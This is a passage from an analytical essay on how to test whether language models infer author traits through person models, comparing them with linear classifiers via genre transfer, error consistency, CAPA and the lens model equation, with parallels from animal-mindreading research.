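People can do this too. Dutch speakers who knew no Portuguese guessed the gender of Portuguese Twitter users correctly 58.7% of the time from 20 tweets each, and French speakers who knew no Dutch got 60.3% on Dutch users. The abstract classifier scored 61.5% and 62.0% on the same users when given 200 tweets from each, but only 57.0% and 50.5% when given the 20 that the human judges saw. Each test had only 200 users, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The human judges presumably have rich models of other people, but because they couldn't read the words, they may have used the same emoji and punctuation as the classifier.

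Grammar can supply an even more stable cue. To say "I am tired" in Italian, a woman writes "sono stanca" and a man writes "sono stanco", whether in a diary or a tweet. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that Italian and Russian often mark the speaker's gender this way and that Dutch rarely does. A classifier that learned the endings could use them in any genre where people describe themselves.

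An experimenter should train an extra classifier in the source setting, using only the cues that seem likely to transfer, such as emoji, punctuation and grammatical endings. If this classifier keeps its accuracy in the target setting, the language model's success there is weak evidence that it models the author's mind.

Topic can affect even function words such as "the" and "of", which look like good candidates for this classifier because people need them for every subject. Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey of research on identifying authors, cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which topic significantly affected four of the ten frequent function words tested. Wang argues that no feature is independent of topic by itself, because the result also depends on how a program encodes and scores the feature and on which texts it has to compare. The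 experimenter therefore has to check that a supposedly stable cue is stable between the two settings at hand.

### Checking that the setting really changed

Topic can make a system look far better at identifying authors than it is. Wang describes a controlled experiment in which a classifier based on three-character sequences identified authors perfectly, but its accuracy dropped to 44.6% when the researchers swapped the training and test domains. The classifier had presumably learned which subjects each author wrote about, in addition to anything it learned about style.

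A test labeled "cross-topic" can also change the topic very little. In one such benchmark, a model that used only content words reached an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the topics had differed, content words should have been nearly useless. Audits of such benchmarks found training and test sets with almost identical topics.

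The same check works for traits. Before testing a language model, the experimenter can train a classifier on topic words alone in the source setting and run it on the target. If the classifier does well, topic cues still predict the trait in the target setting, and the test is too easy.

Wang recommends three ways to separate authors from the circumstances in which they wrote: follow the same authors across genres, compare different authors within one conversation, or control the content by using parallel texts. Following the same authors is especially useful for testing trait inference because it keeps the traits the same across genres. When the source and target contain different people, accuracy may drop because of the people and not the genre. For example, 17-year-olds who post on a school forum are probably an unusual group.

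The texts from a 2024 experiment with GPT-4 are nearly ideal for testing across genres. Each of 155 Czech participants wrote a cover letter, a letter from a vacation, a complaint and an apology, of about 200 words each, and completed a personality questionnaire. GPT-4 predicted the participants' traits less accurately than their partners or outside raters did, and it answered "high" far too often. Researchers could use the same texts to test whether GPT-4's estimate of a person stays the same from the apology to the complaint, even when that estimate is wrong.

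### Language models on lyrics, essays and Reddit posts

In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) tested small and medium-sized open models on song lyrics, a very different genre from blogs and tweets. They gave the models 10,808 songs by 2,973 solo artists and asked for each singer's gender and region of origin, which the study calls ethnicity. The best model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, was right about gender 76% of the time on a balanced sample. It chose the right region out of six 44% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

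Models may recognize published songs. Lafargue and colleagues chose smaller models partly because these tend to memorize less, and in the answers they inspected, the models hadn't recognized lyrics by singers as famous as Eminem and Miriam Makeba. They also translated all the non-English lyrics into English, which removes gendered endings like the one in "stanca". Mistral Small, the most accurate model, did the translating, so some of the lyrics it judged were its own translations. When the original contains "stanca", a model may produce English wording that suits a woman, so some of the evidence could survive translation.

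The 76% is a respectable score for an unusual genre, but we can't tell whether anything transferred. The models weren't trained for the task on one genre, such as blogs, and then tested on lyrics, and their training data surely included many lyrics. Comparing the score with those of two word-based classifiers, one trained on tweets and the other on songs, would have made it easier to interpret. Lyrics are also difficult because the "I" of a song is often a character, and the singer may not have written the song.

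*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4 and four small open models judged personality from three collections of text: 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, the merged Facebook updates of 255 people, and 14,221 Reddit posts. No model was reliable across all three, and none beat the best earlier systems, which had typically been right about 60% of the time. Harbison and Goel's results also differed between introductions, essays and Facebook statuses.

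Too much changed between the collections for this result to show a failure to transfer. The median essay had 726 words and the median Reddit post had 25. The definition of a trait also changed. Di Cursi and colleagues counted Reddit users as conscientious only if they scored very high, so 18% of the posts had that label, compared with 51% of the essays. A model that always answered "conscientious" would be right about 51% of the essays and 18% of the posts, even if every cue kept its meaning. The models leaned toward answering that a trait was present when the prompt described the trait in detail. AUC would be a better measure because a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't affect it.

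The shorter of the two prompts also included the instruction "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person." A model that followed it would have had little need to infer anything about the author, so tests for person models should ask about the author.

### When a chatbot has polished the text

AI rewriting can change the setting while keeping the genre, topic and author the same. It caused errors in the classifiers that Sourati and colleagues had trained on original texts.

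The same change seems to be under way on the internet. Sourati and colleagues measured how much writing complexity varied from month to month in 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 research papers and 379,583 local news articles. The variance fell in all three collections after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped to predict later changes in variance on Reddit and in the papers, but not in the news articles. The study is observational, so something other than AI may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a classifier trained on Reddit stories from 2019 would now be applied to writing that differs from its training data.

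Polishing can make texts less varied without removing information about their authors. Suppose that adults write more complex sentences than teenagers by 0.5 standard deviations, and that polishing pulls every text 30% closer to the overall average. The gap between the groups and the spread within each group both shrink by 30%, so the groups are still 0.5 standard deviations apart, and a classifier trained on polished texts would be just as accurate. If polishing also makes everyone's sentences more complex, the old classifier will label too many authors as adults. Refitting its threshold would fix this.

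Other effects of polishing are harder to repair. A chatbot that corrects all spelling removes spelling as a cue, and reweighting can't restore it. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting amplifies patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppresses others, so the validity of some cues probably changes. To find out how much evidence remains, an experimenter needs to train a classifier on polished texts by authors of known age and compare it with the one trained on the originals.

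A note that a chatbot polished the text should lead a system that models the author's mind to give less weight to grammar and vocabulary, which the chatbot may have supplied, and more to what the author chose to say.

### Translation and the disguised Ethereum document

Translation changes a text more than polishing does because it replaces every word. The author's function words, spelling and favorite phrases mostly disappear, while the topic, the order of the argument and the choice of examples remain. If a model can still identify the author after translation, it must be using some evidence other than the original wording.

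In July 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenged readers to find a document he had published that decade without his name on it. He said it was of medium importance to Ethereum, and estimated that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important.

Someone found it with the help of an AI. Buterin then explained that he had written the text in Chinese in 2024, translated it into English with Qwen 2.5, an open model he ran on his own computer, and corrected the translation by hand. He said the AI had picked up on his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which his disguise hadn't changed.

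This was a hard search. If 2,000 documents were equally likely at the start, the evidence had to favor the right one by about 2,000 to 1 to reach even odds, a shift of 7.6 on the log-odds scale. With 200 documents, the required shift was 5.3. Some of that evidence may have come from ordinary narrowing by date and subject. The solver also knew the author and had to find only the document, which is easier than identifying the author of an anonymous text.

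I think the case is good evidence that disguising the prose doesn't protect a well-known author. It is much weaker evidence about how the AI identified Buterin. He has published a great deal, so a model could know his habits from training, which is the recognition problem again. People are also much more likely to hear about a correct guess in an open contest than a wrong one. The account of which hints mattered comes from the AI's own explanation, which may not describe what it used.

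Even if the explanation is accurate, a way of explaining algorithms can be a set of cues. A classifier could count how often an author gives a numerical example before a formula, or defines a variable in the middle of a sentence. These habits would survive translation and add up like other cues. A controlled version would take texts by several Ethereum researchers who write in two languages, pass them all through the same translator, and compare the language model with a classifier that has features for mathematical explanation.

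### A model that has already read every genre

All these designs assume that the target setting is new to the system under test, as it was for the classifiers in PAN and EVALITA. But a large language model was trained on blogs, tweets, diaries, lyrics and school forums in dozens of languages, and it may have learned separate cue weights for each. For example, it could have learned that "homework" suggests a teenager on a blog and a parent on a forum. It would then stay accurate in the target setting without transferring anything from the source setting.

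Some evidence suggests that exposure to many genres is what helps. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) tested how well systems could tell whether two texts had the same author, using reviews, stories and forum posts. Gemma, an open language model from Google, beat a classifier built on a list of text features in every test, but both lost much of their accuracy when the two texts came from different genres. A version of Gemma trained on a mixture of genres did best on these pairs, beating even versions trained on the exact combination of genres in the test. The task concerned authorship, not traits, but we'd expect mixed training to have this advantage if systems get better at new genres by seeing more of them. Commercial models have seen far more genres than this version of Gemma.

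Choosing an obscure genre or a rare language helps only a little, because it's hard to prove that a model has never seen it. An invented rule, like the fine for slang in the friends' group chat, is safer, and it can also reverse a cue. For example, a chat service could replace slang with standard words in messages from users under 18 and leave adults' messages alone. If slang normally appears in 40% of teenagers' messages and 10% of adults', and the filter catches 95% of the teenagers' slang, then only 2% of teenagers' messages still contain slang. The evidence from slang changes from log(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39, which favors "teenager", to log(0.02 / 0.10) = −1.61, which favors "adult". A control prompt could say that the service removes web links from teenagers' messages, which should not change what slang indicates about age.

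A classifier could also learn the reversal, but only from labeled messages from the new service. With rates of 2% and 10%, it would need about 70 messages from each group for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The language model gets only the description. If its log-odds for messages with slang fall by about 3 under the first rule and hardly change under the control, stored weights for familiar genres are unlikely to explain the result.

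The model could still succeed by simple deduction. If the filter removes teenagers' slang and the message contains slang, the author is probably an adult. A person model must be able to reason this way about how a text was produced, but this deduction requires representing only the author's age group. A subtler rule would require more. For example, the prompt might say that teachers have recently started reading the chat, without mentioning slang, so that the model has to work out who would change their style and how.

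## Comparing the model's errors with those of a linear classifier

Suppose a language model and a linear classifier each judge the gender of the same 100 authors, and each gets 80 right. If the language model adds up much the same cues as the classifier, the two should mostly misjudge the same people, such as the 16-year-old boy who posted hearts. If it works differently, many of its mistakes should be about other people. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which authors were misjudged.

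Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of shared mistakes called error consistency. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people find the same pictures hard, but the measure works for any two judges who answer the same questions. The experimenter scores every answer as right or wrong and finds c_obs, the share of texts on which the judges are both right or both wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated and their accuracies were p₁ and p₂, that share would be

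c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the excess over chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is the kappa that Harbison and Goel used, applied to whether the answers are right instead of to the answers themselves.

Two judges with 80% accuracy would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of texts. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19. Each judge misjudges 20 of every 100 authors, and at 74% agreement they both misjudge seven of the same authors, compared with the four expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

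Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Two networks with quite different designs had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. Pairs of people averaged 0.33, and each network averaged only about 0.07 with people. The researchers concluded that the networks and the people were very likely using different strategies.

A high kappa would have been less conclusive because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, two programs can sort a list in completely different ways and return the same result. A low kappa can also mislead, because a language model that often changes its answer from run to run will have a low kappa with every other judge. The experimenter should therefore run the model twice and measure its error consistency with itself.

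### Unequal accuracies and small samples

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple interpretation of kappa for two judges with the same accuracy. If one judge copies the other's result on a random share of the texts and is right or wrong independently on the rest, kappa equals the share copied. A kappa of 0.19 is therefore what we'd see if the language model copied the classifier's result on 19% of the texts.

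This no longer holds when the accuracies differ. Suppose the language model is right about 90% of authors and the classifier about 70%. Even if the classifier is wrong about every author the language model gets wrong, the two are both right or both wrong on only 80% of authors. Chance agreement is 66%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.14 / 0.34 = 0.41. An experimenter who forgot this might take a kappa of 0.35 as a sign of different methods, when it is close to the maximum.

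Klein and colleagues suggest choosing the test items so that the reference judge is right exactly half the time. Kappa then equals the copied share, however accurate the other judge is. Here, the classifier would be the reference, and the experimenter would draw equal numbers of authors that it classifies correctly and incorrectly. The drawback is that such a sample contains many unusual authors, and probably many wrong labels.

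Kappa also needs a lot of data. With 400 authors, the 95% interval around 0.19 in the earlier example runs from about 0.08 to 0.30. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side would take about 2,000 authors. Klein and colleagues re-examined published comparisons of vision models with people. The general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise.

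### Using probabilities as well as answers

Error consistency uses only whether each answer is right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. First, if one judge gives "teenager" a probability of 51% and the other gives it 49%, their answers differ although their opinions are almost identical. Second, if the author is 17, a judge who answers "25" and a judge who answers "40" are both wrong, so the measure treats them as agreeing.

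Their alternative is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It replaces the observed agreement with the probability that the two judges would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over texts of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

The sum runs over the possible answers o. Chance agreement uses p̄₁ and p̄₂, the average probability that each judge gives to the correct answer. With k possible answers, it is

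c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

The final step is the same as for kappa. CAPA and error consistency are identical when there are two possible answers and every probability is 0 or 1.

Two systems that give identical probabilities can still have a CAPA well below 1 if those probabilities are cautious, as a linear classifier's often are. Suppose both systems give 90% to the correct gender for four-fifths of the authors and 10% for the rest. Their observed agreement is 0.82 and their chance agreement is 0.615, so their CAPA is only 0.53. An experimenter therefore needs to know each system's CAPA with itself before deciding that a value is low.

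A simpler option is to correlate the two systems' log-odds separately among the men and among the women. The groups must be separated because any two judges who do better than chance will give higher log-odds of "woman" to women, so their log-odds will correlate across the whole sample even if they use unrelated cues.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. This suggests adding a second language model to the comparison. If the two language models share many more mistakes with each other than either shares with the classifier, they have something in common that the classifier lacks, which could be a way of understanding authors or just similar training data.

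### Wrong labels look like shared mistakes

Suppose 10% of the gender labels in a data set are wrong, and two judges get every author's real gender right. Each scores 90%, and both are marked wrong on the same texts. Their marks match on every text, compared with the 82% expected by chance, so kappa is 1. Yet neither judge has made a mistake, and they may have reached their answers in completely different ways.

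Less accurate judges have the same problem. Suppose two judges are actually right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, so kappa should be 0. If 10% of the labels are wrong, each judge appears to be right 74% of the time. They still agree on 68% of texts, because a wrong label reverses both scores, but chance agreement falls to 61.5%. Kappa is then 0.17, nearly as high as the 0.19 in the first example.

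Shared label errors do little harm when we rank models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for computer code, points out that a wrong label counts against every model, so its effect largely cancels when we subtract one score from another. The effect doesn't cancel in error consistency, because that measure counts the errors that models share.

Most of the label errors that inflate kappa are easy to find. In the example, both judges appear to be wrong about the same 10 authors in 100, but for more than six of those ten the label is wrong. Rechecking the labels of the texts that both judges missed would bring kappa back to about zero.

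Label errors can also lower kappa if they follow a pattern. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that large image classifiers reproduced the systematic errors in their labels more than small ones did. If annotators tend to label women who write about football as men, a classifier that learns from those labels may repeat the error and be marked correct. A language model that correctly identifies these women would be marked wrong, and the two would seem to disagree about hard cases.

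### Authors whom people and classifiers both misjudge

The Dutch Twitter game run by Nguyen and colleagues gives a kappa for human readers. The players' majority guess about sex was right for about 84% of the 200 users, and the word-counting classifier was right for about 69%. Both misjudged 21 users, about twice as many as expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The players and the classifier agreed on 74% of users, compared with 63% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.30 (95% interval about 0.16 to 0.44). Given their unequal accuracies, the highest possible kappa was 0.60.

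The players shared far more mistakes with the classifier than chance would produce, even though they surely had models of other people and the classifier surely didn't. Some texts give misleading evidence about their authors, and any sensible reader will get them wrong. So a kappa of 0.30 between a language model and a linear classifier wouldn't show that the language model was adding up cues.

*Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger comparison in English. Nine people judged the gender of each of 2,607 Twitter users, as did a linear classifier based on single words. The people's majority vote was right 85.9% of the time and the classifier 82.9%, and they disagreed on 13.6% of users. The people's errors were more often men taken for women, while the classifier's were more often women taken for men. The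 researchers suggest that people put too much weight on some stereotypical words, even though most of the stereotypes were accurate.

Combining the two sets of guesses raised accuracy to 87.7%, so each contained some information that the other lacked. The same check would work with a language model. If adding its log-odds to the classifier's doesn't improve the prediction, there is no sign that the model has any more information about these authors than the classifier does. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because the classifier in this study used only single words, and a judge could improve on it just by noticing phrases.

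Guesses about age need an extra correction. Flekova and colleagues found that people underestimated older users' ages, and that the size of the error correlated at .82 with the user's real age. Cautious judges tend to make this error because they keep their guesses near the average. Suppose two judges each guess halfway between the true age and the average, plus some unrelated noise. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and each judge's noise has one of 5, their errors correlate at 0.5 solely because both judges are cautious. Comparing errors only among writers of the same age removes this effect.

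Some shared mistakes reflect real facts about the writers. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, studied Reddit users whose gender and personality scores were known, and found that personality was related to a gender classifier's errors. Perhaps a man with an unusual personality for his sex also writes in a way more common among women. A reader who pictured his personality accurately could still misjudge his gender, as the classifier did.

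Mistakes that look sensible to a human are also weak evidence that a model represents the author as a person, because a linear classifier can make them too. Wyss and Overdorf (2026), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, trained logistic regression to pick the author of a Reddit comment from 4, 8 or 16 candidates. When the real author was among the candidates, error rates did not detectably differ by gender, generation or native language. The researchers then removed the real author, so that every answer had to be wrong. The classifier now tended to choose someone of the author's gender. It also tended to match the author's native-language status and generation in most of the tests, most consistently with 16 candidates.

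Wyss and Overdorf's classifier had never seen a label for anyone's gender or age, yet when it picked the wrong person, it tended to pick someone from the same group as the true author. People in the same group wrote more alike, or perhaps wrote about more similar things. We might take the same pattern in a language model's errors as a sign of understanding, but a weighted sum of writing features is enough to produce it.

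### The lens model equation

Error consistency treats each judge as a black box. If we can list the cues in each text, we can also estimate how much of a judge's success a weighted sum of those cues accounts for. Researchers who developed Brunswik's lens model worked out an equation for this in the 1960s. The equation is easiest to explain for a trait with a numerical score, such as extraversion.

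The experimenter fits two linear regressions on the same list of cues. One predicts the authors' real scores and the other predicts the judge's ratings. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a leftover part, and the equation adds up the ways in which the two sets of parts can agree:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Achievement: the correlation between the judge's ratings and the real scores |
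| Re | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the real scores |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's ratings |
| G | The correlation between those two weighted sums, which is high if the judge weights the cues as it should |
| C | The correlation between what the two regressions leave over |

Suppose Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.3. The weighted sums account for 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 of the judge's achievement. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the leftover part is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144. The total is 0.576, a quarter of which comes from something a weighted sum of the listed cues does not capture.

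This makes C the most interesting term for our question. A linear classifier that uses only the listed cues has an Rs of 1, so the leftover part of its achievement is zero. A judge that correctly accounts for cases where an exam explains a stiff style should depart from the weighted sum in the right places, which makes C positive. If its departures are misplaced, for example because it relies on an elaborate but false theory of extraverts, Rs falls and C stays near zero.

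But C also rises when the experimenter leaves a cue off the list. Suppose two unrelated cues, exclamation marks and mentions of parties, each correlate 0.5 with extraversion. A judge that adds them with equal weights produces ratings that correlate 0.71 with extraversion. If the experimenter has listed only the exclamation marks, then Re is 0.5, Rs is 0.71 and G is 1, which accounts for 0.35 of that correlation. The other 0.35 goes into the leftover part, making C 0.58. This makes the judge look as though it does something deeper than add up cues, even though it is a linear classifier.

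This problem is severe with language models, since they can pick up any word or phrase in the text. Listing every word as a cue helps, but a regression with more cues than texts can fit the real scores perfectly and leave no residuals. The experimenter then has to fit the regressions on some texts and apply them to others, and the equation holds only approximately. A second analysis should replace the linear regressions with a flexible cue combiner. If C stays high, learned interactions between the listed cues are a less likely explanation, but unlisted cues could still explain it.

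### Why a weighted sum fits so many judges

Psychologists who fitted linear models to clinicians' judgments found that the models often reproduced the judgments well, even when the clinicians described their own reasoning as complex. Hoffman's psychologist, who rated people's sociability, was one example. So we should expect a high Rs from many kinds of judge.

For example, suppose a judge answers "teenager" exactly when a message contains both slang and a mention of homework. Neither cue has any effect alone, so the rule depends entirely on their interaction. If each cue appears independently in half the messages, the best weighted sum of the two still has a correlation of 0.82 with the judge's answers, because messages with more of the cues are more likely to get the answer "teenager".

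Hoffman's warning that a formula can match a judge's outputs without revealing the process therefore applies to Rs. C can reveal more about the process in a case like this. If teenagers were the only people who combined slang with homework, the judge would be right every time, the weighted sums would account for 0.67 of its achievement, and C would be 1. But C can reveal an interaction only if it helps to predict the trait, and perhaps few of the interactions that clinicians describe do.

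### Human or AI? Comparing answers, probes and word counts

Laubrock has compared language models with simple classifiers, text by text, on the task of judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Being human or AI is not a personal trait, but the methods would carry over to traits, and the results show how badly a model's answers can diverge from the available cues.

The study used 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. It tested six small open models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. For comparison, Laubrock trained classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and probes on the models' internal activations. The table gives results as AUC, converted from the study's measure of sensitivity. A value below 0.5 means the answers ranked the texts in the wrong order.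 The arrows show the change from before to after post-training.

| Texts | Word classifier | Probes (median) | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen3 8B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Newspaper segments | at least 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.24 |
| Textbook summaries | at least 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.88 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.49 |

The texts contained many valid cues, and the models' activations also contained information about whether a human or an AI wrote each text. The models' answers mostly didn't reflect this information and sometimes reversed it, with human texts getting higher log-odds of "AI" than AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain the reversal, because it wouldn't change how the texts rank by log-odds.

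Error consistency would have missed the reversal, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Two models that always answer "human" are both wrong about every AI text, so their kappa is 1 regardless of their log-odds.

Post-training made the answers less sensitive in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average fall was 0.34 on Laubrock's scale, on which an AUC of 0.88 is about 1.6. But the size of the effect depended on the prompt's wording, and only 8 comparisons showed a fall with all three prompts. The developers of three of the six models had published each stage of post-training. In two of these models, the answers about the textbook summaries got worse during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example conversations, and later stages changed little.

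A lens model analysis of the chat messages helps explain the reversal. With 34 text properties as cues, G was between −.49 and −.61 for the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models. These models weighted the cues almost backward, and the larger Gemma and Qwen treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI. In this collection, the human messages had more long words and adjectives, and the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. The models' weighting looks like a stereotype of AI writing that didn't fit these messages. Laubrock gives values for G and Re but not for C, so we can't tell from the analysis whether the models used any valid information beyond the 34 cues.

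The most relevant experiment compared individual answers. Laubrock fine-tuned a small model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 2,000 news texts with correct labels. Its answers became very accurate on other news but fell below chance on the chats. A word classifier trained on news also ranked the chats in the wrong order, because some signs of AI authorship in news are signs of human authorship in chats.

The fine-tuned model thus made the same general mistake as the word classifier, but its log-odds correlated more strongly with the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on the original model's activations for news. Across the 300 chats, the rank correlation was .68 with the probe and .32 with the word classifier. The probe's correlation was still .63 after controlling for the word classifier, whereas the word classifier's fell to .06 after controlling for the probe. The shared mistake therefore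 isn't good evidence that the model had learned to count words.

The model's answers therefore followed features it had computed from the text, and counts of words and word pairs captured little of what those features contributed. But the probe is also a weighted sum, with more sophisticated inputs. We would expect the same result from a flexible cue combiner, so the result rules out simple word counting but does not support a person model.

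Laubrock's additional test, which uses hotel reviews, comes closer to testing inference about an author. Guests wrote half of the 1,600 reviews, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotel wrote the rest. A reader with a good model of the writer might notice what someone who had never been there would leave out. A classifier using word frequencies reached an AUC of about 0.96, while the models' answers scored between 0.50 and 0.73. After post-training, the models judged long, detailed reviews to be truthful, although length did not help distinguish real reviews from fake ones. They ignored first-person pronouns, which were more common in the fakes and were the most valid single cue.

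The reviews also show that one shared cue can produce much of the agreement between judges. Before post-training, the models' judgments of individual reviews correlated .75 with one another on average. Most of that correlation came from a shared tendency to judge positive reviews as more trustworthy than negative ones. Within the positive and negative reviews separately, the average correlation was .36. An experimenter who finds that a language model and a linear classifier agree should likewise measure their agreement separately for texts with and without an obvious cue, such as a mention of "my wife", to see whether that cue accounts for most of it.

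All the models in the main experiments had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may use the cues better. In pilot work with the chats, Claude Opus 4.6 also labeled few of the AI messages correctly, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC of .69 to .90, depending on the prompt.

### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares a current language model with a linear classifier, author by author, on a trait such as age, gender or personality. There may be no published comparison of this kind, although it would take little work. Public collections of labeled texts already exist, and researchers would only need to save each system's log-odds for every author instead of reporting an average.

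A good version of this experiment would also include human readers and a flexible cue combiner, because a single kappa is hard to interpret. If the language model's mistakes matched the linear classifier's far better than the readers' mistakes did, weak-cue aggregation would be the more natural explanation. If they matched the readers' mistakes better, we could check whether the flexible combiner's mistakes matched the readers' equally well. Partial correlations like Laubrock's would show whether the readers' judgments still predicted the language model's log-odds after controlling for both classifiers.

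A large set of exam answers like Lee's three would probably separate the explanations better than ordinary texts, since every judge tends to fail on the same uninformative ordinary texts. A linear classifier trained on messages to friends should mistake many of the teenagers for adults. A language model that works the same way should misjudge the same teenagers, whereas a person model should get many of them right. If the classifier judged half of the authors correctly, kappa could be read, as Klein and colleagues describe, as the share of the classifier's results that the language model appears to copy.

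## Testing whether one estimate of the author drives many answers

In most of the experiments so far, the model answers one question about each author. An experimenter can also ask many questions and check whether the answers change together. Suppose a chatbot picks up ten cues to a user's age, such as slang or a mention of homework, and age is relevant to twelve of its responses, such as which film it recommends. If each cue is linked separately to each response, the chatbot needs 10 × 12 = 120 links. If each cue is instead linked to a single estimate of the user's age, and that estimate is linked to each response, it needs only 10 + 12 = 22.

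### An argument from research on animal minds

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to find out whether animals understand what others see and know. They use the term "intervening variable" for a hidden quantity, such as thirst, that links several causes to several effects. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a salt injection all make a rat press a lever for water more often, drink more and tolerate a bitter taste. Connecting each of these three causes directly to each of the three effects takes nine links, while connecting them all through thirst takes six.

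*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes how the psychologist Andrew Whiten applied this idea to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee might see a rival hide food, or see the rival watching while another animal hides it. If the chimpanzee represents both as "the rival knows where the food is", it can use that in several decisions, such as whether to race for the food and whether to call to a friend. Whiten's test is to show the chimpanzee a new sign of the same knowledge, such as the rival watching another animal glance at the hiding place. A chimpanzee with the intervening variable should respond correctly at once, while one with separate links between signs and responses should have to learn new links.

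Heyes objects that an animal with only separate links could also pass this test. The new sign may look like the old ones, so the animal responds to the resemblance. Or the animal may have seen the signs together before, so that one now reminds it of the other. For example, an animal that hides food probably also glances at the spot. Both objections are stronger for language models, which are trained on text where almost every word appears alongside related words. If an unfamiliar slang term changes a model's answers in the same way as a familiar one, the two terms may just have similar internal representations.

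### The logical problem

A skeptic can reproduce any finite set of results with enough rules that map cues directly to responses. Researchers who study animal minds call a version of this difficulty the "logical problem."

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, illustrate the problem with a food competition. A low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go after hidden food if a dominant rival had not watched a person hide it. The chimpanzee may have reasoned that the rival didn't know where the food was, or it may have followed the rule "stay away from food if the dominant was facing it when it was placed". The experimenters added a control in which one dominant watched and a different one then competed. The rule can still explain the behavior if it refers to the particular animal that was facing the food. Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls will never show which explanation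 is right, because an animal can only infer what a rival has seen from something observable, and a rule about that observable thing would predict the same behavior.

They accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables rather than a separate stored link for every situation, but think these variables could be categories of behavior, such as "threat display", with no mental state attached. Andrews (2016) develops the point in *Snipping or Editing?*. A chimpanzee that chooses both a quiet door and an opaque tunnel when stealing food might have the single idea that a competitor detects some things and not others. This idea could connect hearing with seeing without being about anyone's experience, since even litmus paper, which has no mind, detects acid.

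The same ambiguity arises with estimates of the author. A variable that connects slang and homework with twelve responses needs 22 links whether it stands for "the author is young", a fact about a person, or "this text sounds young", a fact about the text.

Heyes is less pessimistic. If the problem were logical, no experiment could solve it, and she thinks researchers have taken too many imaginary rules seriously. A rule deserves attention when there is independent evidence that animals learn such rules. But there is plenty of evidence that training language models produces associations between words, and a network with billions of weights has room for 120 links. So the fact that a shared estimate needs fewer links is a weak argument for it unless an experiment backs it up.

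### The goggles test

In 1998, Heyes proposed an experiment meant to keep skeptics from explaining the result by a rule the animal already had. In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and finds that she can't see, then puts on a blue one and finds that she can. Later she meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from either. She has never watched anyone behave with a bucket on, and the colors are arbitrary, so her reason to prefer the person in blue would come from wearing the buckets herself rather than from watching others.

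Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, ran a version with 47 apes. Some had experience with an opaque cloth barrier, and others with one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All then watched a video in which a man saw an object go under one of two boxes, then stepped behind the barrier. While he was there, another character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man returned and reached between the boxes, the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the original box, where he should have believed the object still was. The other group showed no preference.

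The evidence is fairly thin, since only 30 apes looked at either box during the reach, the difference between the groups had a p-value of .033, and the apes' first looks did not differ between groups. Results from other animals are mixed. In an earlier study, chimpanzees passed when stealing food but failed when the task was to follow someone's gaze. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 pet dogs and found no sign that they took into account what a person could see through a screen.

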